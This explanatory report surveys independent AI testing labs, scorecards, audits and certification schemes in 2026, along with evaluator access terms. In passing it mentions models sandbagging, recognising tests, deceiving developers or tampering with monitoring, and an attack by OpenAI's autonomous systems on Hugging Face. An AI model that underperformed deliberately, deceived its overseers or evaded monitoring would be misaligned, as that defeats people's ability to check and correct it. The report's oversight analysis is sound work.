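# Independent testing labs and published scorecards for AI models

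## What an independent AI testing lab is and who has proposed one

An independent AI testing lab is an organisation that runs its own tests on AI models built by others, or on products that contain those models, and reports the results. Few such labs exist. Most of the scores that buyers and ordinary users see come from the developers, who choose the tests, run them and publish the results when they announce a new model. Even an honest developer can leave readers with little basis for judging a model, because nobody outside the company knows which tests it ran but did not report.

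Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* compares chatbot users to Americans who bought canned meat before the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. The cans looked alike whatever they contained, and people who fell ill could not trace the illness to a particular can. Slanted answers are similarly hard to spot, because the slant may show only on certain topics or over dozens of conversations. Large buyers are not much better placed. A memo from the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to make sure that the models they use are accurate and ideologically neutral, but an agency that relies on the vendor's own evaluation is still letting the vendor grade itself. Forum AI has an interest in this argument because it sells evaluations, but its description is fair. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which compares the regulatory plans of three AI company chiefs, also treats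 self-reporting as the industry's old standard.

Outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a developer lacks, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), but it remains very hard to build a test that reliably measures what its designers intend. Even a lab with no ties to any developer can therefore publish a misleading score.

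### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that a tester applies in the same way to many models. For example, one might consist of three thousand questions about current events and a rule for what counts as a false statement. A scorecard is a published set of grades or scores that compares several models or companies. It may use one benchmark or dozens, and may also cover things no benchmark measures, such as whether a company has a written safety policy.

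Unlike a benchmark, which starts from tasks, an audit starts from criteria. The auditor examines a system, its records or its maker against those criteria and then gives an opinion, as an accountant does with a firm's books. A certificate is a statement that a specific product met a specific standard on a given date. It usually contains no ranking, and it can become outdated if the product changes.

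A model, such as GPT-5.5, is a trained network. A product, such as ChatGPT, is what people use, and it combines a model with the developer's standing instructions, a search tool, filters and an interface. Two products that share a model can answer the same question differently, so a test result means little unless the tester says which model or product was tested.

Provenance means where the training data came from, who held rights in it, and how the developer changed it before use. A model trained on pirated books may answer more accurately than one trained on licensed books, so a lab has to examine provenance and accuracy separately.

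### The older bodies that the proposals copy

Most of the AI proposals borrow from testing bodies in other industries. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the first TÜV to a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. TÜV organisations now inspect cars, medical devices and much else, and the owner or maker generally pays. Underwriters Laboratories, whose commercial arm is now UL Solutions, tests electrical goods and other products for manufacturers, who pay for the work and may put the UL Mark on products that pass. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, buys goods in shops as any customer would, rates them, and is funded mainly by subscriptions and donations. Euro NCAP crash-tests new cars and gives them star ratings. European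 governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups fund it, though carmakers can also pay for tests of their own models. TÜV and UL certify passing products for the clients who pay for the tests, while Consumer Reports and Euro NCAP publish comparisons that include bad results.

### Forum AI: accuracy tests for a monthly fee

Campbell Brown, a former television news anchor who later headed news at Meta, runs Forum AI. Brown founded it with Robbie Goldfarb, a veteran of Meta's trust and safety team. At a conference in Washington in December 2025, Brown argued that chatbots struggle to separate credible reporting from unverified material, and sometimes give a Reddit thread the same weight as a think tank's analysis. *AI Testing Nonprofit Flags Reliability Gaps Amid Push for National Standards* (Saxena, 2025) reports that Brown wanted any federal framework to make companies disclose the datasets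 behind their models, how they test for accuracy, and how performance changes after a major update. Few of the other proposals focus on accuracy and training data.

Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) describes Forum AI as a start-up with $3 million of seed funding, though Saxena calls it a nonprofit. The venture firm Lerer Hippeau led the round, and the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI company, also invested. Forum AI charges a monthly fee to evaluate AI systems and draws on more than 500 experts, some of whom receive pay and others shares in the company. It also offers AI companies new data for training their models on delicate subjects, so it can sell the same developer both training data and evaluations. In its own essay, Forum AI calls for assessors "with no financial stake in the outcome", a standard that a business with these customers and investors would have trouble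 meeting.

It has nevertheless published something that looks like a scorecard. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026 Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and collected 12,542 answers, which it graded for factual accuracy, neutrality and the quality of the sources they cited. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives the share of answers with at least one factual error:

| Chatbot | Answers with at least one factual error |
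|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 9% |
| Gemini | 25% |
| Claude | 41% |
| Grok | 43% |

Many of the errors were small and looked precise, such as a stock price off by a few dollars or a market date off by a day. Others were larger. Gemini put the rise in health insurance premiums in Arkansas at 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

AI judges marked the answers that Forum AI's announcement describes as "expert-judged". Forum AI had first adjusted the judges until they agreed with the consensus of its experts 86% of the time. The exact level of a 9% error rate is therefore uncertain, though random marking mistakes could hardly produce the whole gap between ChatGPT and Claude. The announcement opens with a 90% chance that an answer about the midterms is materially flawed, meaning that it contains a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled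 outlet. Only about one in three answers on voting-relevant topics contained a factual error, so if the two sets of questions are roughly the same, most of the 90% comes from partisan lean and citations to such outlets.

NewsBench grades the sources that a chatbot cites in its answers, and found that about 15% of all answers cited a state-controlled foreign outlet. It does not cover provenance, because citations do not reveal what the developer trained the model on. The provenance half of Brown's programme remains a request to legislators.

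### Verifiers under government licence

Fathom, an American nonprofit, has campaigned for a different arrangement, in which governments license private bodies of experts to check AI models. It calls them independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* presents the scheme as a "third-way solution", voluntary for companies but with a state or federal government behind it. A handout of the same title in the files of the Minnesota House, *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, gives the steps:

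1. A government sets outcomes, meaning goals for safety or acceptable levels of risk, after hearing from the public.
2. It licenses IVOs, and each of them works out technical criteria for deciding whether a company has taken the right measures to reach those outcomes.
3. A developer that wants to take part submits a model, and the IVO checks it against the criteria.
4. If the model passes, the developer may display a seal. A model that later falls short loses its certification, and an IVO that loses its independence from industry loses its licence.

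States would recognise one another's standards, much as they do with driving licences, and Fathom hopes this would lead to a national standard without an act of Congress.

The public would see a pass-or-fail seal with no grade. The seal alone might not attract a large developer, so the handout allows a state to add protection from lawsuits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes this as some legal immunity for companies that prove they meet safety standards. With this protection, a wrongly awarded seal could do more harm than a wrong magazine rating, because it could weaken the legal claim of someone the product injured as well as mislead buyers.

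The weak point is the financial incentive. Developers would presumably be the ones paying for voluntary verification, and a developer with several IVOs to choose from has a reason to prefer the lenient one. The handout relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep IVOs from becoming lenient. Whether that would work depends on how closely the state monitors them, and a state that could monitor them closely enough might have less need of private verifiers.

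Legislators in several places have taken up the idea, but they have not always meant the same thing by it. In California, two Democratic legislators announced in June 2026 that they were amending their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, to work together on standards for third-party assessment (MLex, *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study, due on 1 November 2026, of whether the state should develop such a framework and, if so, whether it could license the verifiers. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (July 2026) concerns third-party checks on whether AI developers comply with transparency and safety requirements, which is closer to an audit than to a product test. Members of the U.S. House released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence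 Act on 4 June 2026, which would require independent verification organisations (IVOs) to have a licence to operate (Digital Policy Alert, *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation*, 2026).

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verifiers must examine models with their own tools, not just read a company's paperwork. Fathom compares this to a crash test. The verifiers would test for the threat of catastrophic harm, so they could pass a model that gets a third of its election facts wrong.

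### UL Solutions: a mark for products with AI inside

UL Solutions already offers certification for products that contain AI. It published a set of safety criteria, UL 3115, on 31 October 2025 and announced a certification service based on them three days later (UL Solutions, 2025). UL 3115 is what the company calls an Outline of Investigation, a document it writes for technologies that have no established UL standard yet. The assessment covers robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias. A product that meets the requirements may earn the UL Mark.

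UL Solutions tests products, typically devices with built-in AI that the maker may keep updating wirelessly after sale. It says the same requirements will later serve as a basis for services covering AI processes and systems. As in its older business, its customers are the companies whose products it certifies. The public sees the mark but no scores, so a buyer comparing two marked products can tell that both met the criteria but not which does better.

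UL Solutions also advises customers on how to use AI in developing their products. Combining advice with certification is a known conflict-of-interest risk. The company recognises this in its medical-device work, where it refuses to consult for certain customers whose products it assesses under European and British rules.

### An industry body or a federal agency

The proposals with the most powerful backers concern only the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the design he gives in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the body would maintain benchmarks, and any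 model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. Developers would at first share these models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous ability in cybersecurity and biology, for attempts to get round safety guardrails, and for signs of deception. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. Once the protocol had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

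Most of the money would come from industry, because Hassabis thinks the body could not otherwise afford first-rate staff and enough computing power. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that most board members would be independent. At first the body would consult developers on its tests, and it would only later have the skill to write tests that developers could not see in advance. The essay encourages developers to publish model cards, which are technical descriptions of their own models, but it does not provide for a public table of results.

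FINRA is a debatable model. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects the complaints against it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it, and a former head of enforcement has called its fines too low. The most concrete complaint is from SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG is not neutral, since it works for litigators, but it is still striking that a body funded by its members labelled none of them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected to a different part of the plan and wanted a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory testing.

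Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for a government regulator in an essay a month earlier. He compares AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated, and takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. In a framework published alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) calls for mandatory tests for catastrophic risks and disclosure of the results. The risks it lists are biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. According to Quartz (2026), the framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

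Under Anthropic's plan, each developer would hire at least one outside evaluator with no financial ties to it and publish a risk report at least every six months. According to The Decoder, the plan would also have someone rate evaluators and assign them to developers, to stop companies from shopping for the most lenient one. The IVO scheme leaves this problem largely to licensing. Koivula and Tlaie had suggested a simpler remedy in 2025, a common fund into which each leading company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund, rather than the company being tested, would choose and pay the assessors.

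The proposals differ most on what happens when a model fails. Anthropic would let the government block or reverse a release. The federal discussion draft would require attorneys general to ask a court for an order. OpenAI published its plan eight days before Anthropic's, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that it gives the evaluator no power to block a release. The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work, including the organisations that would do the assessing, does not exist yet.

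Hassabis had hoped his proposed body would be working, under federal oversight, before the end of 2026. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The article also quotes the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel". Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). As of early December 2026, the companies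 had not announced a launch.

The new authority may not be a testing lab. Its planned work includes supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, and accrediting auditors. Whether it would run tests itself was still under discussion in September, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese financial news site's account of a story in The Information. One difficulty is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government, already does some of this testing, and the working group had not agreed on how to divide the work. The plan also lacks federal oversight, the feature that FINRA's defenders would point to first.

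### More plans for danger than for accuracy

Most of the 2026 proposals are about catastrophe. For example, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts four things as a critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, and deception by the model against its own developer that materially raises catastrophic risk. A false answer doesn't count unless it leads to one of these, even if it is widely repeated.

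It makes sense to test for danger first, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen could do irreversible harm, while people can often check a wrong date. Public money and political attention have gone to that work accordingly. Work on accuracy and provenance is smaller and more scattered. It includes Forum AI, with its $3 million; a blind testing programme at NIST, the US standards institute; and Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies models whose makers had consent for the training data. The gap is wider because Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier and Anthropic's framework leaves out small developers. A cheap chatbot on a pharmacy's website could fall well below both thresholds and still misstate a dose.

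## What a benchmark, a scorecard, an audit and a certificate can each claim

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about medicines, and hires a testing lab to examine it. The lab should first decide what claim it wants to be able to publish, because that determines what it has to examine. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives outside evaluators advice from nine countries and the European Union. It also recommends that evaluators know why they are testing and define what they want to measure before they pick a test.

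With invented figures, the four instruments could support these sentences:

| Instrument | What the lab could publish |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The 3 March version of the chatbot answered 388 of our 400 questions about medicines correctly. |
| Scorecard | It scored higher than four of the six other chatbots that we tested on the same questions. |
| Audit | The company's records and controls bear out its claim that a pharmacist checks every change before release. |
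| Certificate | On 3 March the chatbot met a named standard, which requires at least 95% correct answers and no dangerous dosing error. |

A customer probably wants to know whether the chatbot is safe to rely on, and none of the four sentences goes that far.

Benchmark results can be narrower than they look. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports a mean accuracy of 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini. The researchers asked four patient questions about each of 20 cancer drugs and compared the chatbots' statements with fact sheets from a specialist advice centre. They measured completeness separately, so an answer could be fully accurate and still leave out a warning. The result is good evidence about those four questions but weak evidence about other medical questions, such as a child's dose of paracetamol.

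A scorecard adds a comparison, and the comparison depends on the mix of questions. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of drug queries in Thailand, ChatGPT got every question right on general product information and on side effects, while Gemini and Copilot did better on pharmacology. A lab could change the overall order by including more pharmacology questions. Each category had only four questions, so a single answer could move a category score by 25 percentage points. All three chatbots did poorly on medicines for children, which an overall ranking would not show.

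An audit makes a claim about the company, which can be true even if the company's chatbot gives mediocre answers. A certificate needs a pass mark, which the lab or a standards body should set in advance. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen (2025) advises evaluators to define the acceptable range of results before they run a test, and to disclose which version they examined. In *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues (2024) trace certification to metrology, the science of measurement, whereas people build benchmarks mainly to find the best model. The best model may still be too poor to certify. The UK's AI Security Institute thinks the science of testing is too young to certify any model.

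### Testing the model or the product

The pharmacy chain probably rents its chatbot's underlying model from a large developer. The lab could send its questions directly to that model through the developer's API, the interface other software uses to access it, or type them into the chatbot on the pharmacy's website.

A test of the model is useful to everyone who builds on it, and a fix by its developer can improve many products at once. But the test leaves out whatever the pharmacy has added, such as a database of patient leaflets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen things that can change a product's behaviour while the model stays the same, including some that are easy to overlook, such as the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations or rules that send some users' questions to a different model. A lab that grades the pharmacy's chatbot on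 a test of the model alone risks what the paper calls an abstraction error, which is a wrong conclusion about a whole based on a test of one part.

A test of the product comes closer to what customers get, but it is harder to repeat. The company can change a filter overnight without changing the product's name, so the lab has to report the test date as well as the version. The result may not hold for long after that date.

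A score also depends on the test settings, including how the questions are worded. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always score every model's answers by the same rules, but it gives them more freedom over how they ask the questions. A lab may tune the wording for each model until the model performs well if it wants to know what the model can do at its best, but it should ask as customers ask if it wants to know what they will experience. Tuned wording supports the claim that a model can answer the questions, while customers' wording supports the claim that it does answer them in ordinary use. It is often unclear which claim a published score supports.

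There is some evidence that the way a test is set up can change how models rank. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their rankings of models with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, on the same questions. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship, averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks. It was 0.25 on four others, which accept a free answer only if it exactly matches a label. The likely reason for the lower figure is that HELM showed the models worked examples first and the newer study did not. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the figures are rough.

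When a lab tests a model with search switched on, it is partly testing the web pages the model finds. In the Thai study, Copilot cited the British National Health Service and Drugs.com, but also Pantip, a discussion forum. If search is off, the lab is testing what the model learned in training, which may predate a change in the recommended dose. Either test is legitimate as long as the lab reports which one it ran.

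These choices narrow "the chatbot is accurate about medicines" to a claim the lab can defend, such as "On 3 March the chatbot on the pharmacy's website, with search on and default settings, correctly answered 388 of 400 single questions in English."

### Whether the test measures what its name claims

Even the longer sentence will mislead readers if the lab prints it under the wrong heading. If the lab calls its 400 questions a test of "medicines safety", readers will assume that a chatbot with a high score gives safe advice. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named for. The idea comes from psychology, where testers had the same trouble with intelligence and depression, which nobody can measure directly with an instrument, as they can temperature. A related idea, external validity, is the degree to which test results hold in ordinary use.

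Most benchmarks have not had much scrutiny of this kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences, each of which introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They found that:

- 78.2% defined the quality they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition of their subject.
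- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took their questions only from data that was readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part.

The last of these habits can subtly distort a result. For example, the AIME, a school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them does not predict how well it would handle the awkward numbers common in a pharmacist's dose calculations.

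These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Those are unlikely to be much better documented.

When a benchmark has weak validity, the problem often lies more in how people interpret the results than in the questions. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning. For the pharmacy, the equivalent stretch would be treating a test of facts about drugs as a test of giving good advice about them.

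A lab can also use data to check whether a benchmark measures the quality it is named for. Two tests of the same quality should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different qualities should agree less. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found 48 of them usable for this check. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. "Knowledge" benchmarks agreed with "reasoning" benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, so a medicines scorecard with a column for each might well show nearly the same ranking twice. Test format was a better predictor of which benchmarks agreed than the quality they were supposed to measure.

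The clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias that developers often report for new models. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The tested models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests.

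This comparison needs caution, because generally able models tend to do well on everything, which makes all the capability rankings similar. Weak agreement among safety tests may also mean that "safety" covers several separate things. The benchmarks did separate two qualities well, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Models that were good at the first tended to refuse too many harmless requests. A lab testing the pharmacy's chatbot would need both kinds of benchmark, because a chatbot that declined every question about doses would get an excellent score on a test of refusals alone.

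### From a test score to advice that people use

The most direct check on a test is whether its scores predict performance in use. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, checked this for MedQA, a benchmark built from US medical licensing exams. They matched each exam question to ten real patient records in which the doctor's plan included the same drug or diagnosis, then tested models on both the questions and the records. If a correct exam answer were good evidence of competence, a model should do much better on the cases matched to questions it got right. GPT-4 was correct on 28% of all cases and 29% of those matched to questions it got right. For Llama 3, the figures were 48% and 56%.

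The ranking of those two models also reversed from the exam, where GPT-4 had beaten Llama 3 by 71% to 54%. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which makes the comparison less reliable, and matching records by a single drug or diagnosis is crude. Both models are now old, so their scores are less useful than the method, which a lab with a hospital partner could repeat on current models. MedQA is also less suited to the pharmacy because it favours questions about diagnosis over questions about treatment.

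A test built on patient records still doesn't show how well patients do when they use the model themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess at home. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

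The loss happened in two places. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, often because people had not described all their symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion from those they received. Scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these failures, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while people using it scored below 20%. Tests in which another AI model played the patient also overestimated how well people would do.

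The three models in this trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are also well behind current ones. A newer chatbot may ask better follow-up questions, so the gap today could be much smaller, but a benchmark of complete, well-written questions can't measure it. To claim that the pharmacy's chatbot helps customers, the lab has to test it with customers.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Similarly, an audit opinion may not show how much the auditor examined. An auditor who reads a company's policy and interviews two managers may write the same opinion as one who spends a year with full access to its systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference in audits of companies that develop frontier models.

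| Level | Time | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals; sample logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments; some training data | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
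| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and staff; continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper ties confidence to access because access determines how much an auditor has to take on trust. Suppose the developer of the model behind the pharmacy's chatbot claims that it tests every new version on questions about medicines before release. At AAL-1 the auditor could read the policy and run its own test, but would mostly have to believe the developer about what happened inside the company. At AAL-2 it could rerun some of the developer's tests, read the release checklists, and confirm that customers receive the model being audited. At AAL-3 it could watch each release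 as it happened. At AAL-4 it should catch even a developer that had falsified its logs. Auditors at the lower levels can therefore find honest mistakes and carelessness, but a developer that set out to deceive them would have a fair chance of succeeding.

These levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, though they are easy to misread as grades. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. In practice, readers will mostly see favourable conclusions, because the arrangement lets companies fix problems before the auditor publishes.

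In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It expected AAL-3 to be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Several of its authors work at organisations that assess AI, so they have some interest in the demand for audits, although they are open about how little an AAL-1 audit can show.

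The scheme does not cover the pharmacy, which only uses someone else's model. But the paper argues that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if somebody had audited the underlying model too.

### What an audit should cover

An assurance level describes how deeply an auditor looked, but a reader also needs to know what the auditor looked at. NTIA, the US Department of Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, gives a broader list of questions in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). The first are whether the system suits its intended or actual use, and whether its processes, controls and performance are as the company claims. If the auditor stops there, the audit only validates claims. The sentence about the pharmacist who checks every change would come from this kind of audit.

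A fuller audit would also ask:

- whether the company has reduced the risks enough;
- whether the data for design, training, testing and operation is of adequate provenance, quality, relevance and breadth, and whether the company governs it properly;
- whether the company consults the people affected, monitors the system, deals with new risks, and gives the power of review to someone outside the development team;
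- whether it keeps adequate documents, discloses the system's limits in plain language, and contributes to a database of incidents;
- whether people can understand the system well enough to question its answers.

The largest difference between NTIA's list and the AAL scheme is that NTIA's list includes the provenance of data among the things to be judged. AAL auditors see some training data at AAL-2 and all of it at AAL-3, but they use it to investigate four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence. These don't include whether the developer had the right to use the data, so an AAL-3 auditor could in principle publish nothing about a collection of pirated textbooks in it.

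The weakness of NTIA's list is that it repeatedly uses the word "adequate" without setting a threshold. Two auditors should agree on whether a pharmacist signed off every change, which is close to a yes-or-no question, but they could easily disagree about whether the leaflets in the database are of adequate quality. One organisation that commented to NTIA wanted audits to stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors were to be liable for false assurance. Where no agreed standard exists, NTIA accepts that an audit may have to weigh many factors, and it considers it critical to disclose the audit's scope and method.

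### Why tests and audits need each other

An audit of records alone can approve a chatbot that gives wrong answers. A pharmacy may have a sound review policy, complete signatures and a licensed database, but its chatbot may still misread a table and double a dose. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) assess both how an organisation built a system and what the system produces, because they regard each as an incomplete signal of quality. They assume that good processes lead to better systems, but acknowledge that their framework does not prove this. Their trials were small, covering a document-tagging tool, a tool for allocating housing help, and six interviews with experts. Until someone shows how strongly good procedures predict good answers, an auditor who wants to vouch for the answers has to test them.

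A test without an audit has different gaps. The lab sees only the version the company shows it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer usually runs many versions at once, and that an examiner may pick the most visible or best-behaved one. The pharmacy might use a stricter chatbot on its public website than in the app it gives its staff. The lab also can't tell from the outside which tests the company left unreported, or whether anyone reads the complaints about wrong doses. How much of this a lab can examine depends on the access it negotiates and on who pays for the work.

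Readers can't reliably tell from a report's name what kind of work went into it. Bogen notes that people often use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Kim and colleagues use "audit" for a check on a system's outcomes and "assurance" for a check that also covers the company's processes, so they could call a report an audit even if nobody had examined the company's records.

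## How a lab gets access to a model and stays independent of its maker

A lab can test the pharmacy's chatbot without permission because it is on a public website. The lab needs the company's permission to read the complaint log or interview the pharmacists who approve changes, and the company can attach conditions. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) makes the same distinction between evaluations that outsiders can do alone and those that need the developer's help. Developers generally have more say over what a lab publishes when they give it deeper access.

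### What each kind of access allows

A lab can test the public product through ordinary accounts, much as Consumer Reports buys goods in shops. The maker then has little chance to prepare a special version, and the lab can publish without anyone's approval. But the lab can't see which model produced an answer, or whether the maker changed a filter halfway through the test. The maker can also cap the number of questions, forbid automated questioning in its terms of service, and close the accounts of anyone who breaks those terms. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes calls for "safe harbors", meaning legal protection for outside evaluators. Without that protection, a lab that tests a product against its maker's wishes risks a lawsuit.

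Paid access to the developer's API makes a test faster and easier to repeat. The lab can send thousands of questions automatically, usually choose a particular version of the model, and often turn search on or off. The developer still withholds the training data and often the model's full reasoning, and once it retires a version, outsiders can't repeat tests on it. The lab's questions also pass through the developer's servers, which is a problem if the lab wants to keep them secret.

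Neither route normally lets a lab test a model before release. The lab needs a contract for that. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from some of these contracts. Outside testers have received early versions of models and versions with fewer safeguards. Some have also seen a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal that the model is deliberately underperforming. In return, testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to check that it is accurate and reveals nothing confidential.

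The excerpts define confidential information broadly, to include the terms of the contract and the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the time the lab wants to publish. If a lab found a serious fault and OpenAI responded by shelving the model, the lab would need OpenAI's written permission to tell the public. One excerpt lets a lab reuse its own work only for non-commercial purposes, which could be awkward for a lab that sells its reports. METR and Apollo Research, two groups that test frontier models, have published reports after this kind of review. Readers can't tell what OpenAI removed from such reports, or whether there were others it did not approve.

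*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. It is harder to justify for an accuracy test, because the developer could correct the model's answers to the tested questions and leave similar mistakes in place.

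Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough. A model can do harm while its developer is using it internally, the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo cites the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this kind of work itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

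With internal records and staff, a lab can check the developer's own tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the leading developers' industry body, describes three ways to do this:

- **Rerunning the tests.** The lab may need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the procedure, down to the prompts and scoring rules. It can catch coding errors and results that depend on small changes of wording, but a rerun of a badly designed test is still badly designed.
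- **Reviewing the method.** The lab needs the test designs and the reasons for them. It can find that a test of dangerous skills measures only general knowledge, but it can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs.
- **Reviewing the whole argument.** The lab needs the safety claims, the evidence for them and the rules for deciding on release. It can find gaps in the reasoning, but it may have to take the underlying results on trust.

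In each case the developer can choose which records to hand over and which employees the lab may meet.

### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations to get inside access: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce.

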